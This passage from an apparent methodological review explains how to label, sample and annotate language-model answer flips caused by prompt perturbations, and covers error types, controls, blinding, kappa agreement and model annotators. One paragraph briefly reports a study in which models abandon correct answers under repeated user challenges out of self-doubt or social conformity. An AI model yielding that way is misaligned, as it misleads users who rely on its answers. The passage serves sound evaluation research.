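| Wrong fact | 7.4 | 21.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 34.4 | 12.9 | 96.0 | 97.9 |
| Wrong rule | 24.7 | 21.1 | 25.7 | 33.3 | 38.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong calculation | 61.6 | 36.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Other or unclear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The types of error depend most on the benchmark. Almost all errors on SimpleQA are factual, because its questions ask for facts. On MMLU-Pro, calculation errors make up 61.6% of new errors and 36.8% of fixed ones, while misread problems make up 6.3% of new errors and 21.1% of fixed ones.

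Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added text affects answers differently in the two directions. But new errors can only appear on questions that the model often gets right without the text, and it interprets most of these correctly, so a new error is more likely to be a slip than a misreading. The difference may therefore reflect which answers can get worse and which can get better, rather than two effects of the text.

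The samples are also small. The MMLU-Pro percentages are consistent with 190 pairs from 38 questions that got worse and 95 pairs from 19 that improved. The five pairs for each question probably tend to share a label. If so, misread problems account for two or three of the 38 questions and four of the 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

The labels describe what a model wrote, which may not be why its answer changed. For instance, an arithmetic slip may only justify an answer the model had already given.

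Still, the labels can help developers choose a remedy. When Zhang and colleagues set GPT-5.4 to high reasoning effort, calculation errors largely disappeared, but the model still answered the wrong problem or used the wrong rule on some questions. More reasoning is therefore a more reliable remedy for slips than for misreadings.

Flips caused by other kinds of perturbation need their own labels. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) classifies flips that occur when a user keeps challenging a model. Its two most common labels, self-doubt and social conformity, together cover half of the cases. Neither would make sense for a flip caused by a doubled space. The types that Han and colleagues propose describe where a failure arises inside a model, so they can't be assigned by reading responses.

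### Correct answers with faulty steps

A positive flip needs one more label, because the right answer may come from a corrected error or from faulty steps that happened to lead to it. Zhang and colleagues' scheme can't separate these cases, since it covers only the mistake in the wrong response and assumes the response with the right answer is correct throughout.

Sometimes the response doesn't show whether the model reached its answer through sound reasoning. GPT-5.4 correctly chose E in the vowel question but didn't mention Z, so the right label is "unclear" until its answers to similar questions provide more evidence. Negative flips need the same check on the baseline answer, because if the model was originally right for a bad reason, the flip doesn't show a loss of sound reasoning.

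### Changes in what an agent does

When a model acts as an agent, the result alone can hide an important change. Arora and Liu's agents had to submit a form if the patient's record was in order and stop if it contained an error. A submission counted as a success only if every field was correct, and a stop counted only if the agent gave the correct reason.

Arora and Liu distinguish changes in an agent's decision from changes in correctness alone. The decision changes when an agent submits a form in one run and stops in another. Only correctness changes when the agent stops both times but gives the correct reason only once. The table compares all changes in behavior with changes between success and failure across 180 cases.

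| What they compared | Changes between success and failure | All changes in behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs of one agent | 19 | 70 |
| Three runs of another agent | 24 | 77 |
| Three agents produced by repeating the same setup process | 63 | 123 |

On 51 cases, counting each case once, the first agent failed every run but behaved differently between runs. For example, it could wrongly stop on a valid case in one run and submit a form with mistakes in the next. An ordinary flip count would leave out these changes, even though a delayed form and an incorrect one cause different problems for the patient.

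On valid cases, every change was in the agent's decision. The three agents in the last row submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 valid forms, so they differed mostly in whether they submitted forms at all. No perturbation caused these changes, but the same distinction would be useful in a prompt study. It also complements the error labels, which describe why an answer was wrong but not what the agent did as a result.

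### A negative flip, step by step

GPT-5.4's answers to 22 ÷ 2 + 9 show how much can depend on the first step. The reference answer, 20, is correct, and both responses are complete. Both first choose 19, and only the response without the meaningless text later corrects it to 20.

A grader that takes the first option as the answer would mark both responses wrong and record no flip. Zhang and colleagues' grader takes the final choice, so it records a negative flip. Grading the final choice is better here, because a reader of the first response would conclude that the answer is 20.

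The edit passes the second step because random letters can't change a sum. Zhang and colleagues present the question as an example from the group whose accuracy changed by more than 20 points. The flip is therefore probably persistent rather than due to chance, but new runs would have to confirm this.

The final label is "negative, wrong calculation". It should come with a note that the model started from the same wrong answer both times and corrected it only once. Without the note, the label would suggest that the added text made the model unable to add.

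### A positive flip, step by step

In the saw question, a manufacturer has direct costs of $13 and overhead of $10 per saw, and has to find the lowest price that avoids a short-term loss. GPT-5.4 chose $23 without the meaningless text and $13 with it. Each response gives only one answer, so extraction is not a problem.

The reference answer, $13, is defensible, but the question's wording is ambiguous. The manufacturer has to pay the overhead whether or not the saw sells, so in the short term any price above $13 is better than no sale. At $15, however, the accounts would still show a loss once they included overhead. The flip can stay in the analysis with a note about this ambiguity. If the correct answer were $23, this would be a negative flip.

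The meaningless text doesn't change the costs or the question, and the evidence that the flip is persistent is the same as for the sum. The first response adds correctly but uses a wrong rule, because it includes overhead that should be left out. The second response states the right rule and explains that overhead doesn't change with one more saw, so the label is "positive, wrong rule, repaired".

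A follow-up question could test that label by asking what price the manufacturer needs to avoid a loss in the long term. That price has to cover overhead as well, so the answer becomes $23. A model that can apply the rule should output $13 for the first question and $23 for the second, while one that has only switched to ignoring overhead will output $13 for both.

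## How should flips be chosen for close reading?

Researchers who want to know how common each kind of error is should list every flip and read a random sample. Published studies have mostly chosen flips in other ways, each of which leaves out some information. For example, Zhang and colleagues printed GPT-5.4's answers to the sum and the saw question as illustrations, so these answers show that such errors happen but not how often.

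### How published studies chose their cases

Tran printed twelve flips, all from right to wrong, and left out the answers that the same edits corrected. Each example is convincing because Tran chose edits that a person could easily make by accident. The set has three examples for each of four kinds of edit, but it is less varied than that suggests, because all three examples for confusable words involve the same swap, "off" for "of".

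Han and colleagues patched and switched off parts of each model on only its first 60 negative flips, because they lacked the computing power to study more. A random sample of 60 would have needed the same computing power. Which flips come first depends on the order of the problems, which the paper doesn't give. Changed names alone caused about 93 flips in Mistral, 80 in Llama and 62 in Qwen, so if the name changes came first in the file, all 60 cases for every model would be name changes. The analysis would then include no changes of number format, which caused about two-thirds of the flips.

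Zhang and colleagues were more systematic. For each question where accuracy changed by at least 20 points between conditions, they paired right responses from the condition where the model did better with wrong responses from the condition where it did worse. This cutoff leaves out smaller changes and every question where accuracy stayed the same.

Some of those wrong responses would have occurred anyway. Suppose the added text lowers accuracy on a question from 60% to 30%. Wrong responses rise from 40% to 70%, so the model's usual error rate accounts for 40 of every 70 wrong responses with the text. Attributing all of them to the text would count the model's ordinary mistakes as new ones. Labeling the wrong responses from the condition with higher accuracy too would show which errors became more common.

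### Drawing the sample

A better plan has five steps:

1. List every flip in both directions, with the item, the perturbation and the results of repeated runs.
2. Count each item once, however many perturbations flip it. Otherwise, an item that flips under ten paraphrases is ten times as likely to come up as one that flips under a single paraphrase. If several perturbations flip an item, pick one of them at random to read.
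3. Divide the flips by direction, type of perturbation and persistence.
4. Draw at random within each group.
5. Draw controls at random from the items that stayed right and the items that stayed wrong.

Counting each item once gives the share of fragile items with a given kind of error. To get the share of all flips, researchers can weight each item by the number of perturbations that flipped it.

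Researchers should decide how to select and judge flips before reading any of them. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions to answer before an error analysis, including how many outputs to read, how to sample them and how many judges to use. Writing down the answers beforehand makes it harder to keep drawing flips until a striking one turns up.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* used a similar design to check its French edits. It drew 10 questions at random for each combination of seven datasets and three kinds of edit, for a total of 210. Reviewers also checked 26 questions for which one of two screening models had failed to give a valid verdict. Keeping the two sets apart is good practice because suspicious cases help find problems but would distort an estimate of how common they are.

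### Why controls matter

An error that appears in many flips may be just as common in cases that did not flip. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of models that debate a question before answering. They found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, so anyone who read only the failed debates would have blamed these errors too much. But groups kept a mistaken approach after a correction in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

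The comparison is imperfect because the model that annotated the successful debates didn't know how they had ended, while the instructions for the failed ones presupposed a failure. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large differences. A flip study can avoid this problem by mixing flips with controls and giving annotators the same instructions for both.

Control items that stayed right show how often the model makes a slip and still reaches the right answer, and those that stayed wrong show which mistakes it makes regardless of the perturbation. If calculation errors explain 40% of negative flips and 40% of the answers that were wrong both times, there is no sign that the perturbation causes calculation errors in particular.

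Flips are also more common on items where the model's answer was already uncertain, so a difference between flips and controls may reflect that uncertainty. Some of the controls should therefore have a baseline probability of being answered correctly similar to that of the flipped items.

### The plan applied to 110 flips

For the 60/50 perturbation in the 1,000-item example, drawing 25 items from each of the four outcomes gives 100 items to read:

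| Outcome | Items | Items read | Items that each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative flip | 60 | 25 | 2.4 |
| Positive flip | 50 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Right both times | 740 | 25 | 29.6 |
| Wrong both times | 150 | 25 | 6.0 |

There is only one perturbation here, so the flips don't need to be divided by type of edit. Suppose repeated runs show that 24 of the 60 negative flips are persistent. A proportional sample of 25 would then contain 10 persistent flips and 15 others. If there were also three types of edit, the sample would split into six groups of only about four cases each, too few to draw conclusions about any one group.

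The last column of the table shows how to weight the results. If 10 of the 25 negative flips and 5 of the 25 positive flips involve a calculation error, the estimate for all flips is 10 × 2.4 + 5 × 2.0 = 34 out of 110, or 31%. The unweighted share is almost the same (30%) because the two groups are similar in size.

Weights matter more when the sample favors one kind of flip. Suppose the researchers focus on persistent negative flips and read 20 of the 24 persistent ones and 5 of the other 36. They find calculation errors in 10 of the persistent flips and 1 of the others. The raw share is 11 of 25, or 44%. But each persistent flip they read represents 1.2 flips and each of the others represents 7.2, so the weighted estimate is 19.2 of 60, or 32%.

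Samples of 25 give only rough estimates. If 10 of 25 negative flips involve a calculation error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar flips with such an error is roughly 21% to 61%. For just the 60 negative flips in this test, the interval is narrower, about 25% to 57%, because the researchers have already read 25 of them. If 5 of 25 positive flips also involve a calculation error, the difference between the two samples could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.22).

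A sample may miss some types of error. If a type makes up a tenth of cases, a random sample of 25 has about a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of missing it. For a type that makes up a twentieth, the chance is 28%. To keep the chance at or below 5%, researchers need to read about 3 ÷ (the type's share of cases), which is 30 cases for a tenth and 60 for a twentieth.

A small team could read all 110 flips. Sampling saves more work in studies with thousands of flips, because the width of the intervals depends mostly on how many flips the team reads, not on the total.

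### Hiding the perturbation

Annotators who know which response followed the perturbed prompt may look harder for mistakes in that response, so they should see the responses in random order, without labels. Zhang and colleagues' instructions to their annotator model meet this standard in one respect. They identify the right and wrong responses but not which one followed the meaningless text.

Typos are harder to hide because a response may quote them. Annotators can instead label the responses in two passes. They first see only the original question and describe what went wrong. They then see the perturbed question and judge whether the edit could explain the mistake. Comparing the labels from the two passes shows how much the second pass changed their minds.

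When responses are sampled, annotators should read several from each condition, perhaps five, because a single response may contain a rare slip. If the model adds 11 and 9 incorrectly in four of five responses with the perturbation and in none without it, the label "wrong calculation" is much more reliable than after one pair. The responses all belong to one item, so they should count as one case in the totals. Reading five per condition for all 100 items means reading 1,000 responses, so a team with less time could read fewer for the controls.

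### Agreement between annotators

Two people should label every case independently and report how often they agree before they discuss their differences. Agreement after discussion is always higher, but it doesn't show whether someone else could apply the same definitions. Cohen's kappa, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

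The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people decided which of 17 error codes applied to AI agents' work on reasoning tasks. They agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but κ was only 0.472. Chance alone would therefore produce about 75% agreement, probably because most codes don't apply to most cases.

Broad labels can be much more reliable. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a mistake into a model's written reasoning and had the model continue. Two people labeled 500 continuations by whether the model ignored the mistake, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. They agreed on 97.4% of them (κ = 0.93). They never disagreed about whether the model had followed the mistake, and 12 of their 13 disagreements were about whether it had ignored or corrected it.

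If annotators can't apply a label consistently, researchers should redefine it, merge it with another or drop it. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning, dropped two labels whose κ stayed below 0.3.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can be good at judging whether an answer is right but much worse at judging why it is wrong. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 checked twelve models' answers to mathematics problems in eleven languages. Native speakers who reviewed 179 of the responses agreed with Claude almost perfectly on which answers were correct (κ = 0.932), but hardly better than chance on whether a model had noticed a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused it (κ = 0.093).

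People could apply the category fairly consistently. When a second group of native speakers labeled the same cases, κ between the two groups was 0.659 on the cases where both gave a definite answer. Beesetty then gave Claude the same instructions as the people, and its κ with the second group rose to 0.636, so the original instructions had caused most of the problem. They told Claude to look for evidence of every error type in every response, which may have encouraged it to find errors, while the people answered one yes-or-no question. The instructions also differed in other ways, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

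Half of the failures fit more than one category, and the software assigned the first that matched, so the order of the categories also affected the results. Changing the order moved this category's share of failures from 26.4% to 76.4% for the same responses. Zhang and colleagues also told their annotator to stop at the first label that fit, so their percentages may depend on the order too. Recording every label that applies would be safer.

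In another test, Jia and Mu reworded the instructions for their annotator model. Of the continuations that did not follow the mistake, the annotator labeled between 4.0% and 89.2% as ignoring it, depending on the wording.

Some labels are harder for models to apply than others. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people agreed closely on the categories (κ = 0.906), while two language models agreed on 90.3% of responses with no failure but on none of those in which an early error spread unnoticed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) replaced a model annotator with a person because the model had used only three of the five labels in fifty judgments.

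Models may also attribute too few flips to faulty questions. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that read images, three of the authors checked 127 questions and, by majority vote, judged 15.7% ambiguous or wrongly annotated. The corresponding figures were only 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The sample deliberately included extra questions that one of the models had flagged, so 15.7% isn't the rate among all the flips in that study.

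The results are better for simple judgments. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), an annotator model and two people labeled 100 random responses by whether the responding model had mainly tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Agreement (κ) was 0.94 between the annotator model and each person, and 0.96 between the two people.

Using two models doesn't replace using two people, because models tend to make the same mistakes and may agree on a wrong answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between different kinds of model from different vendors.

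A reasonable compromise is to have people label the random sample and a model label the remaining flips, with the model using only the labels on which it agrees with people. *BiasTrace* used a small part of its human labels to choose a model and its instructions, and kept the rest to test the choice. Testing on the same labels used to make the choice would overstate the model's agreement with people, for the same reason that a prompt chosen for its score tends to do worse on new questions.

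When a model and people disagree consistently, researchers should reread the questions involved. Much of the disagreement in Beesetty's study came from two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations left out the fact that certain puppies had spots. Claude labeled 27 of 32 responses to these versions as dropping or misusing a detail, while the two groups of native speakers gave that label to only 4 and 8. The models had solved the problems as written, but the reference answers relied on the missing detail.

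### When to stop reading

Researchers can stop looking for new categories when further random cases no longer reveal any. Until then, they need a label for cases that don't fit the existing categories. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used "other", asked annotators to explain each use of it, and revised the categories in response.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of code written by AI agents, stopped after two consecutive batches of 50 produced no new categories. This rule is fairly strict, because an error type that makes up 3% of cases has only about a 5% chance of being absent from 100 random cases. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) used random batches of 30 and stopped once the rate of new categories stayed below a set threshold for two batches.

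Finding broad categories takes far fewer cases than finding narrow ones. Pitre and colleagues took random samples of their 3,211 failed debates and counted how many of their categories appeared. Samples of 50 debates included all six broad categories and 81% of the 26 narrowest ones. Reaching 95% of the narrowest took 500 debates, and reaching 99% took 2,000. The researchers had already defined these categories, and recognizing a new category is harder than drawing a sample that includes a known one.

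A lack of new categories can also mean that the annotator has stopped noticing differences. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a language model found no new themes after the first 15 interviews. A trained researcher needed 20 to 30 interviews for the common themes and all 99 for the more scattered ones.

Once the categories are settled, unread flips give a fairer estimate of how common each category is, because researchers will have shaped the definitions to fit the flips they have already read. In the worked example, the first draw leaves 35 negative and 25 positive flips unread, which is enough for this estimate.
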